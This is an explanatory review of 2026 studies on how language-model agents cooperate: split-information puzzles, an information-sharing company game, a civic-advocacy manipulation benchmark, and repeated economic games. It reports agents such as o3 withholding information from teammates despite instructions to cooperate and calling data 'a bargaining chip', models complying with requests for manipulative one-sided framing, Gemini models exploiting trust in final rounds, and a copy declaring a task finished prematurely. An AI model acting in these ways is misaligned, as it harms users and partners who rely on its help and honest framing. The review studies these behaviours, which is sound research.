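Mazes are only one kind of problem, and an unusually unforgiving one. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to 32 tasks and 11 models from seven providers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They call the difference between the solo score and the pair score the collaboration tax.

Their tasks fall into three groups. Spatial tasks include solving mazes and finding a route through one-way streets. Relational tasks involve networks, such as working out who is whose ancestor in a family tree when each copy knows only some of the parents. Constraint tasks include scheduling meetings across time zones when each copy knows the availability of half the participants. Each model did each task 50 times alone and 50 times with a copy. Sun and colleagues also gave one model both halves. The table shows the average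 scores for all 11 models.

| Task type | Alone, full problem | Alone, both halves | With a copy | Share of solo score lost | Part of the loss due to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% | 85% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% | 86% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% | 80% |

On spatial tasks, the average score fell by 0.049 (0.748 − 0.699) when a model working alone had to combine two halves, and by another 0.273 (0.699 − 0.426) when it had to work with a partner. The second drop is 85% of the total loss of 0.322. Across the three groups, coordination accounts for 80–86% of the loss. (The shares in the fifth column are averages of separate results, so they differ slightly from shares calculated from the average scores.) This is strong evidence that the models can usually combine the halves when they have both, and that most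 of the loss comes from having to do so with a partner.

The order of the three groups was the same for all 11 models. Sun and colleagues point out that one wrong step spoils the rest of a path, whereas a wrong answer about one ancestor doesn't affect the other answers. Similarly, most path tasks earn credit only up to the first invalid move, while a schedule earns credit for every meeting that fits. Part of the ordering may therefore reflect how much one mistake lowers the score, rather than how hard it is to talk about space.

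A few losses were negative, meaning the pair did better than the model working alone. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on constraint tasks, where the conversation may have given them extra chances to catch an error.

Sun and colleagues also paired the weak GPT-4.1-nano with each of three strong models. These pairs scored between 0.71 and 0.76, much closer to the strong models' scores with their own copies (0.80 to 0.93) than to GPT-4.1-nano's score with its copy (0.35). Which model spoke first made little difference. With GPT-5 as the strong partner, the pair scored 0.706 when GPT-5 opened and 0.756 when GPT-4.1-nano did, the reverse of the o3 result in the mazes. The advice to let the stronger model start may hold only for mazes or for particular models.

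### Where the conversations fail

Sun and colleagues identify four stages at which a conversation can go wrong, and give an example of each:

1. Grounding fails when a copy makes a claim that neither half of the problem supports. On a street map, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls with the rows and columns swapped, much like the confusion between the two copies of Grok 3. The false walls then carried over into the agreed route.
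2. Querying fails when neither copy asks for a specific fact it lacks. In a logic puzzle about houses and the people who live in them, two copies of GPT-4o-mini held six clues each. They took turns announcing clues, asked for none, and got one of the 12 answers right.
3. Integration fails when nobody sets out the combined facts before proposing an answer. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step of a maze and then ended the conversation, four messages after it began.
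4. Re-derivation fails when the partner doesn't work through the answer again before accepting it. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall in one cell, described the same cell as open a few lines later, and declared the task finished before its partner could reply.

Sun and colleagues derived the stages from 700 descriptions of failed conversations that GPT-4o-mini had written. They sorted the descriptions into 16 groups and assigned each group to a stage. A model then labelled all the conversations between identical copies, and four human experts labelled 100 of them as a check. The model's labels agreed reasonably well with the experts' majority view, though least well on re-derivation.

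The stages are not fully distinct, since 67% of the failed conversations went wrong at two or more of them and integration never failed on its own. Another 13% passed all four checks and still produced a wrong answer. The list therefore doesn't cover every failure, but it makes failures concrete enough to try to fix.

### A prompt that recovers part of the loss

Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage. Each copy had to cite a source for every claim about a number or position, either its own half or something its partner had said. It had to ask a specific question in its second message and write down the facts from both halves before proposing an answer. Neither copy could finish until the other had visibly redone the working.

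With all four instructions, the pairs recovered 38% of the loss (95% interval about 24% to 52%), an average gain of 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recovered about 27% of the loss on spatial tasks and 53% on constraint tasks, though the second figure is very uncertain. The pairs still scored below the model working alone on both types of task.

The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain. In a separate comparison of 31 tasks, Sun and colleagues report a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, which is less than half as large. They don't name the models in the prompt experiment, but the starting score of 0.402 is well below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models, so the experiment probably used weaker ones. Stronger models, which lose less to begin with, may gain less from the same prompt.

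It is also unclear why the prompt worked. The conversations had slightly fewer turns but 43% more text, so the copies may have benefited partly from writing out more of their reasoning. Removing the instruction to redo the working cut the recovery from 38% to 10%. Removing the instruction to combine the facts only cut it to 36%, although failing to combine them had been the best single predictor of the loss in ordinary conversations. These estimates have wide intervals, but they suggest that the behaviour most closely associated with failure is not necessarily the one to fix.

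### Does the loss shrink as models improve?

Sun and colleagues report that the loss shrinks steadily with capability, and that the weakest models lose about half of their solo score. But they sorted the models by the size of the loss, and any list sorted that way shows a steady decline. A separate measure of capability is needed to show that the loss shrinks as capability rises.

GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.945 to 0.869, a loss of 8%. The average loss for all 11 models was 28%, so the strongest solo performers lost relatively little. In the maze study, larger models and models that reason before answering also usually did better in pairs, with exceptions such as Grok 3.

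The results for weak models are harder to interpret. The design assumes that a model finds the task easy alone, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.575 when given the full problem. When a model like that does badly in a pair, the difficulty of the puzzle may be as much the cause as the difficulty of working with a partner.

Pairs compare better with single agents when they can divide the work. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put models in a simulated home, where they had to find objects and put them in the right places. A single agent got 60 steps, and two agents got 30 each. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better as two agents than as one. The second agent helped because it could work in one room while the first worked in another. In the split-information puzzles, the second copy only holds facts that the solo model already has, so a pair's lower score on them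 is a poor reason to avoid using two agents on work they can divide.

Liu and colleagues also found that models that did well alone tended to do well on a harder version of the task, in which each agent could enter only some of the rooms and the agents had to pass objects to each other. The clearest exception was InternVL3.5, a family of open models, which did well alone but poorly with a partner. It performed worse with a second agent even when the agents could work separately.

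### A model's value to a group

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Compositional RL* (October 2026). They asked how much a group of models gains from having a particular model in it. They call this gain the model's compositional strength, and estimate it by removing the model and measuring how far the group's score falls. If a group scores 80% with a model and 77% without it, the model's compositional strength is 3 points. A negative figure means the group did better without the model.

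They formed five pools of three to eight models, and tested them on 12 datasets with 12 ways of combining models. Some methods send each question to the model that seems best suited to it. In others, the models debate or criticise one another's answers, or are trained to work together. The five pools and three families of methods gave 15 settings in which to compare solo scores with compositional strength. The relationship was not statistically significant in 12 settings and was weak in the other three, with correlations no larger than 0.29. The 12 included all nine settings that used pools of strong general models, such as the pool of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

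The two findings don't conflict, because compositional strength and the collaboration tax mostly measure different things. Feng and colleagues did not split the information between the models, so a model could contribute just by answering a question well. Under some of their methods, the models never talk to each other, so a model could be excellent at grounding and get no credit for it.

Compositional strength also depends on which other models are in the group. If two equally good models know the same things, removing either one hardly matters, so both score near zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method undervalues such models. A weaker model that knows something unusual could score higher than either. *MoCo* (2026), an earlier study released with the software they used, points to the same effect. It found that combinations beat single models in 61% of cases, and that methods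 for combining models benefited most from diversity among them.

Three features of the data also make a relationship hard to see. First, the strong pools contain models of broadly similar ability, whereas Sun and colleagues compared models as far apart as GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5. A narrow range of ability usually weakens a correlation, as it does with benchmark scores. Second, each compositional strength is a difference between two imperfect measurements, and the smallest dataset has only 99 questions, so a single answer can shift a score by a full percentage point. Finally, the correlations mix results from datasets of very different difficulty. Where every model scores above 90% alone, no model can add much.

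A training experiment in the same study suggests that solo ability does matter. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, to give better answers by itself, and then put it in a group with three larger models. Depending on the training method, the group improved in 19 or 21 of 24 settings. In one of the exceptions, the model gained 6.2 points alone on a multilingual test, but the group's score fell by 3.6 points. On 40 olympiad problems unlike those in its training, the group scored 20 and 25 points lower with two versions trained this way than with the untrained model. Training that rewarded the group's answer rather than the model's own improved the group in all 24 settings, by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average.

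These results suggest that a model's solo score is useful for only some choices. When two agents must exchange private information, a much stronger model should lose less performance from working in a pair. But a model's leaderboard position says very little about whether it would improve a group of three good models, and running the group with and without it is a better test.

### Partners with the same goal

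In the maze and tax studies, both copies want the same result and get the same score. A copy loses nothing by sharing a map, and withholding it would hurt both. The studies therefore test coordination and provide little evidence about whether a model would help when helping brought it no benefit. This gap matters because *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) reports that some agents withhold information even though they understand the task.

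When a conversation fails, the design also doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability to cooperate or the tendency to do so. A copy that never shares its map may have failed to infer that its partner needs it, or may just not tend to volunteer information, and the score is the same in both cases. The success of the prompt doesn't show which explanation is right, because an instruction to ask questions could help both a model that can't work out what to do and one that can but doesn't do it unprompted.

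Pairing a model with its own copy also removes some common causes of disagreement. In the mazes, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between identical copies than between different models. Because the copies' interests never conflict, a model could get a perfect score in these experiments and still mislead a partner with different goals.

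## Experiments that separate unwillingness to help from inability

A team of AI models may score poorly because the models are unwilling to help each other or because they are unable to. Similarly, a colleague who never sends the file you need may not want to help you, or may have missed your message.

Experimenters can narrow down why a team of agents fails by having software do part of the agents' work. If the software makes every request and the team still does badly, the agents' requests can't be the main problem. If the software instead answers every request and the team then does well, the agents know how to ask for information and use it, so the problem is probably what they send each other.

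### Ten agents that can help for free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut used this approach in *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026). Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with some of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Every agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces picked at random. In its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds each piece. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps a copy.

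Each task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and the group's revenue is the sum of all ten agents' revenues. Sending a piece to another agent can raise that agent's revenue, and therefore the group's, but it leaves the sender's own revenue unchanged.

Every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. An agent that follows this instruction should answer every request, while one that maximises only its own revenue has no reason to answer or refuse. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap. Unlike in a social dilemma, where an agent gains by defecting, an agent here gains nothing by refusing.

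The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Pieces requested in one round arrive in time for the next, so a task takes two rounds, and ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, which serves as the ceiling. The average is slightly above 200 because copies of the pieces spread as the game goes on.

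### Automating one side of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models released in 2025, with five runs of each in the ordinary game. They then added two conditions. In one, software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, software truthfully answered every request, and the agents decided what to ask for. The agents still had to submit their own tasks in both. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of the ceiling:

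| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Fulfilment automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

o3 came close to the ceiling when software answered its requests, so it could request information and submit tasks, but it did no better than at baseline when software made the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they withhold information. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when software made its requests and badly when it had to make them itself, so it seems to share information readily but request it poorly. GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't in the table, did badly in all three conditions.

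o3's baseline was also low in other set-ups. It reached about a quarter of the ceiling in games of 30 rounds, and 18% of it with 20 agents.

### What the agents wrote

Agents had to explain their strategy in a "private thoughts" field in every reply. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, bargaining, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Words about trading appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's entries and less than once per 1,000 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

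This is good evidence that o3 treated the game as a negotiation. It is weaker evidence of why it did so, because the agents wrote these entries to explain themselves to the experimenters, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the entries may rationalise a choice rather than cause it. The search also counts "leverage" as bargaining even where an agent just means "use", though that probably explains little of such a wide gap.

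Yadav and colleagues say the trading language is surprising because the environment has no financial framing. But the prompt is about a company with budgets and sales figures, and a board near the top shows how many dollars each agent has earned, so a model could easily take the task for a competition.

### Instructions, a bonus and hidden rankings

The experimenters also tried three changes to the ordinary game. The first added the best policy to the prompt, written as three short steps. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shared truthfully. The third hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. The table shows the change in completed tasks.

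| Model | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |

The bonus is the most useful of the three for diagnosis, because it gives even a selfish agent a reason to share. With it, o3 went from 34 tasks to 100, as you would expect of a model that could share but had no reason to. But a selfish agent should then have answered every request, and o3 still reached only half the ceiling. The improvement did not come mainly from answering more requests, since the share o3 answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of completed tasks it actually submitted rose from 45% to 77%.

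GPT-5-mini gained more from instructions than from the bonus, although the automated conditions had suggested that its problem was withholding information. One of the three instructed steps is to send information to agents that request it, so the instructions could help a model that withholds information as well as one that doesn't know what to do.

Results were mixed when the rankings were hidden. GPT-4.1-mini's 114% gain was a rise from 12 tasks to 25, and Claude Sonnet 4's apparent loss was within the uncertainty of the runs. Hiding the rankings may not have caused either change, because the agents lost their earlier thoughts at the same time.

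### Is "unwilling" the right word?

The experimenters' summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative* for general readers says that many of the models "refused" to help, and it distinguishes unwilling models from unable ones. The results for o3-mini don't fit this distinction well. At baseline it answered 94.6% of requests and reached half the ceiling. When software made the requests instead, it fell to 17.2%. An unwilling model should be unwilling in both conditions, and extra requests shouldn't make a willing one do worse.

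Two other measurements help to explain the fall. With requests automated, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them. A task needs four pieces, so if each request has the same independent chance of an answer, the chance of getting all four at once is 0.765⁴, or 34%. At baseline it is 0.946⁴, or 80%. The model also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95.4%. Together these changes would reduce its output to

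(0.34 / 0.80) × (0.607 / 0.954) ≈ 0.27

of the baseline level, and the actual figure was 0.34. The calculation is rough, since agents can answer late and may already hold some of the pieces. But it suggests that a moderate drop in answering, plus a failure to hand in finished work, is enough to account for the collapse. Failing to submit your own finished task isn't withholding, so the condition with automated requests doesn't measure willingness alone.

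The number of requests may be the cause. If the 100 pieces start evenly divided, each agent gets about seven automated requests in the first round and has to handle them all in one strictly formatted reply. A model could lose track of some without meaning to withhold anything. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's private thoughts contained the phrases about withholding or bargaining, even though the runs in that analysis averaged just 27 tasks.

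The response rates may be unreliable. The appendix gives o3-mini's baseline rate as 94.6% in one place and 70.5% in another. In the 20-agent test, every model's rate is 0.85 times its 10-agent rate, so the 20-agent rates look calculated rather than measured.

The case for unwillingness is much stronger for o3, which wrote about bargaining and responded to the bonus. But o3 may also have held back because it expected to lose whatever it sent. The prompt describes sending as a "transfer" and never mentions that the sender keeps a copy, and one o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." An attentive agent could have discovered from the directory after its first send that it kept a copy, but adding a sentence to the prompt that says so would show how much of o3's reluctance came from this mistake.

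### When agents don't know whom to ask

The public directory makes the game easier because agents always know who has what they need. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) has no such directory. Its agents form a network in which each can contact only its neighbours. One agent receives a task that requires particular software tools, and each tool has a single owner somewhere in the network. Requests have to pass from neighbour to neighbour until they reach the owner, and the result has to come back.

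Teams of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B completed 5.2% of the tasks. Explicit instructions to seek help, return useful results and forward requests raised this to only 7.8%. When Cheng and colleagues instead told the first agent who owned each tool and gave it a shortest route to that owner, success rose to 33.6%. Reluctance is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, since knowing the route wouldn't make a reluctant agent more helpful. The small gain from the instructions is weaker evidence against reluctance, because o3 was also told to cooperate.

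A fixed rule that forwards every request to all neighbours did even better, at 40.6%. But this rule both removes the need to choose a route and prevents agents from deciding not to forward a request, so the result can't show which change mattered.

### Do more capable models help less?

Yadav and colleagues report that capability does not predict cooperation. They compared each model's baseline score with its Chatbot Arena rating and found a correlation of 0.16. With eight models that is very imprecise. The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

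1. The converted value is artanh(0.16) = 0.16.
2. Its standard error is 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.45.
3. The 95% interval is 0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.45, or −0.72 to 1.04.
4. Converted back, this is a correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8.

The data are compatible with anything from a strong tendency for more capable models to do better to a fairly strong tendency for them to do worse, so the study found no link but can't rule one out. The baseline score also combines asking, sending and submitting, so even a precise correlation wouldn't isolate willingness. The most striking comparison, o3 against o3-mini, is a single pair. In Google's pair, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

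Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) got different results with newer models in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. They tested 13 models, most released in the second half of 2026. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after trying only eight inputs per function. The copies didn't know that they all had the same functions. The prompt mentioned a message board without telling the agents to use it or saying who else might read it.

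Models that did better alone tended to post more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna posted nothing, GPT-5.6 Terra about 7 messages per run, GPT-6.1 Sol 28 and GPT-6 Astra 35. Google's Gemini 4 Argon posted about 29, and its average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect. However, three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, posted nothing.

This is evidence that several recent models share without prompting, but not that they would share if they got nothing in return. Each agent's instructions concerned only its own score, and posting could bring in useful data from others. Because the instructions didn't ask agents to share, the models that stayed silent weren't disobeying them.

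In another version, Eichhorn and colleagues replaced the board with a note in a shared folder, in which a fictitious agent asked for data. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 found the note and none replied. Some agents running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their work or might not be trustworthy. A Terra agent planned to share its data but finished without doing so. Counting replies does not distinguish agents that may have used good judgement in ignoring an unverified request from those that forgot to carry out a plan.

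### Keeping the dispute and changing the request

Experimenters can also keep the situation fixed and change what the user asks for. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) does this with DiffCoop-Civic, a set of 10 invented local disputes over issues such as bike lanes that replace parking, the site of a homeless shelter, and water limits in a drought. Each dispute includes a side that wants help, four groups with a stake in the outcome, and four facts. No second agent takes part. A cooperative answer helps the side that asked while representing the facts and the other groups' concerns fairly.

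To check ability, Shah and colleagues asked for a fair compromise, and separately for the most manipulative of four strategies to be identified. They then made three requests for advocacy:

- **Honest advocacy:** a strong two-minute statement that is open about the best concern on another side.
- **Omission:** the sharpest possible framing, with brief caveats, that keeps opposing concerns from dominating.
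- **False consensus:** a framing that makes it sound as if reasonable people already agree.

A Claude model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several scales. The manipulation scale measures support for tactics such as strategic omission, and the dissent scale measures how accurately the answer represents opposing concerns. The last column of the table shows the share of false-consensus requests that the tested model refused or redirected towards something legitimate.

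| Model | Manipulation, honest → omission | Dissent, honest → omission | Manipulation, false consensus | Refused or redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 1.0 → 2.6 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 → 2.5 | 4.9 → 2.7 | 3.4 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 → 2.1 | 5.0 → 3.2 | 2.1 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.1 → 2.2 | 4.5 → 2.4 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.1 → 2.3 | 3.6 → 2.4 | 2.9 | 0% |
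| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.1 → 1.6 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 3.3 | 10% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.0 → 2.2 | 4.7 → 2.7 | 4.0 | 0% |

Across the seven models, the request for omission raised manipulation by 1.17 points (95% interval 0.99 to 1.37) and lowered dissent by 1.67 (1.40 to 1.93). The stronger models were clearly able to do better, since they scored at or near the top for honest advocacy, and the Claude models scored nearly perfectly on the ability tests. Qwen 2.5 1.5B represented opposing views poorly even when asked to be honest, so its small drop is weak evidence about its propensity.

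Claude Haiku refused or redirected every request for a false consensus but went along with the milder request. A test with only the first kind of request would have given it a perfect score. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusals separately from how cooperative the answers are.

The prompts themselves partly cause the shift. In one, the user asks the model to be open about an opposing concern, and in the other, to keep caveats brief, so a model that follows instructions will represent dissent less fully in the second case. Short caveats are also normal in a two-minute pitch, and the average manipulation score under this request was only 2.2 out of 5. The experiment shows that these models will give up some balance when a user asks them to, but not that they would leave out opposing views without being asked.

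A model's other instructions also affect how far it goes along with the request. Shah and colleagues added a short system prompt that told the model to consider everyone affected, represent opposing concerns accurately and redirect manipulative requests. Under the request for omission, GPT-5.4's dissent score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and its manipulation score fell from 2.1 to 1.3. Gemma 4B improved less, with its dissent score rising from 2.7 to 3.4 and its manipulation score falling from 2.2 to 1.7.

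Shah and colleagues describe DiffCoop-Civic as a pilot. The intervals reflect variation among these 10 disputes, not among real ones. The judge wasn't given the name of the condition, but it was given the full prompt, including any request for brief caveats. It also came from the same family as two of the models it marked. A second judge's scores were usually within one point of the first's, which is a loose standard when the main effects are between one and two points. The only human check was by one of the experimenters, who marked 30 answers from Claude Sonnet knowing which request had produced each one.

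## Economic games as tests of cooperation

In the company game that Yadav and colleagues designed, models lost nothing by helping, so the game could not show whether a model would make a sacrifice for a partner. Economists have long used short games in which cooperation does require a sacrifice, and researchers now test language models with the same games. Most of this work uses social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

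### How a model plays a game

A model plays a game by replying to a prompt with a choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, builds each prompt from the rules, the history of the game so far, and a question asking for the next move. In round 7 of a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the rules in the prompt give each player 3 points if both choose J and 1 point if both choose F. If they choose differently, the one who chose F gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt also gives the total number of rounds, lists the first six, and ends with a request to choose J or F. A program finds the letter in the reply, works out the points and writes the prompt for round 8.

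Labeling the options with letters keeps words such as "cooperate" and "betray" out of the prompt. Affonso picks one of six pairs of letters at random for each game and shuffles the order of the options, so a model's habit of choosing J or the first option should not be mistaken for cooperation.

The partner can be a copy of the model being tested, a different model, or a script such as Tit for Tat. A script follows the same rule against every model, which makes comparisons fairer, but the choice of scripts affects the results. For example, a model that copies its partner's last move will keep cooperating with a script that always cooperates and will hardly ever cooperate with one that always defects, so its average cooperation rate depends on how many scripts of each kind the experimenter includes.

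### Early results and the role of reasoning

Affonso took the three-part prompt from *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025). According to the summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), that study found that a capable model did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest is rewarded, but failed in games like Bach or Stravinsky.

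Other early work used the public goods game, a social dilemma for groups. In Teo's version, four players have 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so a contributor gives up 1 token and gets 0.4 back, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributes. But whatever the others do, a player earns the most by free-riding, which means keeping their own tokens and still receiving a share of the pot. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less as the game goes on.

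*Corrupted by Reasoning* (David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found much more free-riding among reasoning models than among ordinary ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed about 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4. The reason given in o1-mini's output was that free-riding was the best way to maximise its own gain. These results raised the worry that training models to reason better makes them less cooperative.

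But Llama and o1-mini differ in much more than reasoning. Affonso's data include a closer comparison, between three pairs of related models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3% of moves with extended reasoning and 39.8% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 26.5% with it and 28.5% without. In the third pair, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek V3 (36.6% and 31.0%). Reasoning therefore seems to matter little in these games. Llama 3.3 70B was generous in the earlier study but cooperated in only 19.9% of moves here, so its generosity may have depended on the details of that game.

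### Similar skill, very different cooperation

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, coordination games and ten games of cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models played similarly in games of competition and coordination. On scales from 0 to 1, their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and their competitiveness scores from 0.28 to 0.38. Scores for strategic depth, which reflect how many steps ahead a player reasons, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. In one of the games used to measure strategic depth, each player guesses two-thirds of the average guess between 0 and 100. If the others average 50, the best guess is 33. If the others all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0.

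Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people, which is near the middle of this range, but that figure comes from single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, while the models mostly played ten rounds.

Affonso concludes that capability benchmarks cannot reveal how cooperative a model is. The evidence is indirect, because the study compares cooperation with skill in other games, not with headline scores. The results also suggest some link between cooperation and general ability. Among the small OpenAI models, each "mini" model cooperated more than the smaller "nano" model of the same generation (38.5% against 15.1% for GPT-4.1, and 6.3% against 1.5% for GPT-5). The four most cooperative models were all large Claude models.

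### Shifts between generations

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's generations and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. OpenAI's figures run from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, so they compare models of different sizes. Sorting the models by product line gives a more mixed picture:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
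| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

OpenAI's small models clearly became less cooperative. Its full-size models became less cooperative and then recovered. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, but its Pro models did not. Upgrading a model can still change how an agent behaves. A company that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini gets an agent that defects in 94% of moves instead of 50%. These rates therefore should not be assumed to hold for later models, such as the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models that Eichhorn and colleagues tested.

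### The effect of different partners

The nine frontier models in the study (the four large Claude models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) played only scripted partners, with one trial for each combination of game and partner. The other 16 models played the scripts, one another and copies of themselves, with five trials each. Fewer trials make the frontier results less precise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is 63.8% to 79.3%. The difference in partners is a more serious problem, because nearly all the models cooperate more with partners that cooperate.

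Claude Opus 4.6 seems far more cooperative than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but its partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. Affonso's figures on how models respond to a partner's last move allow a rough correction for this difference. Haiku cooperated in 68.5% of rounds after a partner cooperated and 5.1% after a partner defected.

1. With its own partners, Haiku's expected rate after the first round is 0.50 × 68.5 + 0.50 × 5.1, or about 37%.
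2. With a mix of partners like Opus's, it would be 0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1, or about 51%.
3. The same calculation for Opus, which cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, gives about 68%.

Correcting for how much their partners cooperated shrinks the gap between large and small Claude models from 31 points to 17. The correction is probably too large, because a model that cooperates also draws more cooperation from partners such as Tit for Tat. Still, a good part of the gap may come from the partners the models met.

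Affonso also calls the developer the strongest predictor of cooperation. That fits Anthropic's large models, which all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%. The developer is a much weaker predictor for OpenAI's models, which range from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's, which range from 8.3% to 56.8%.

### What an average hides

Two models can cooperate equally often for different reasons. Affonso looks at what each model does in the last round, when its partner can no longer retaliate, and how it responds to the partner's previous move. All figures in the table are cooperation rates.

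| Model | All rounds | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
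| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 have almost the same average, but 4.5 cooperated about half as often as 4.6 in the last round. Each played around 90 games, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round 9 and in none in round 10. People usually cooperate in 10–20% of last rounds.

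Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models build up trust and then exploit it. The drop in the Gemini models' cooperation is strong evidence that they take the end of the game into account. The Claude models' behaviour is harder to interpret, because they may care about the partner or, as Affonso acknowledges, may not apply backward induction to these choices.

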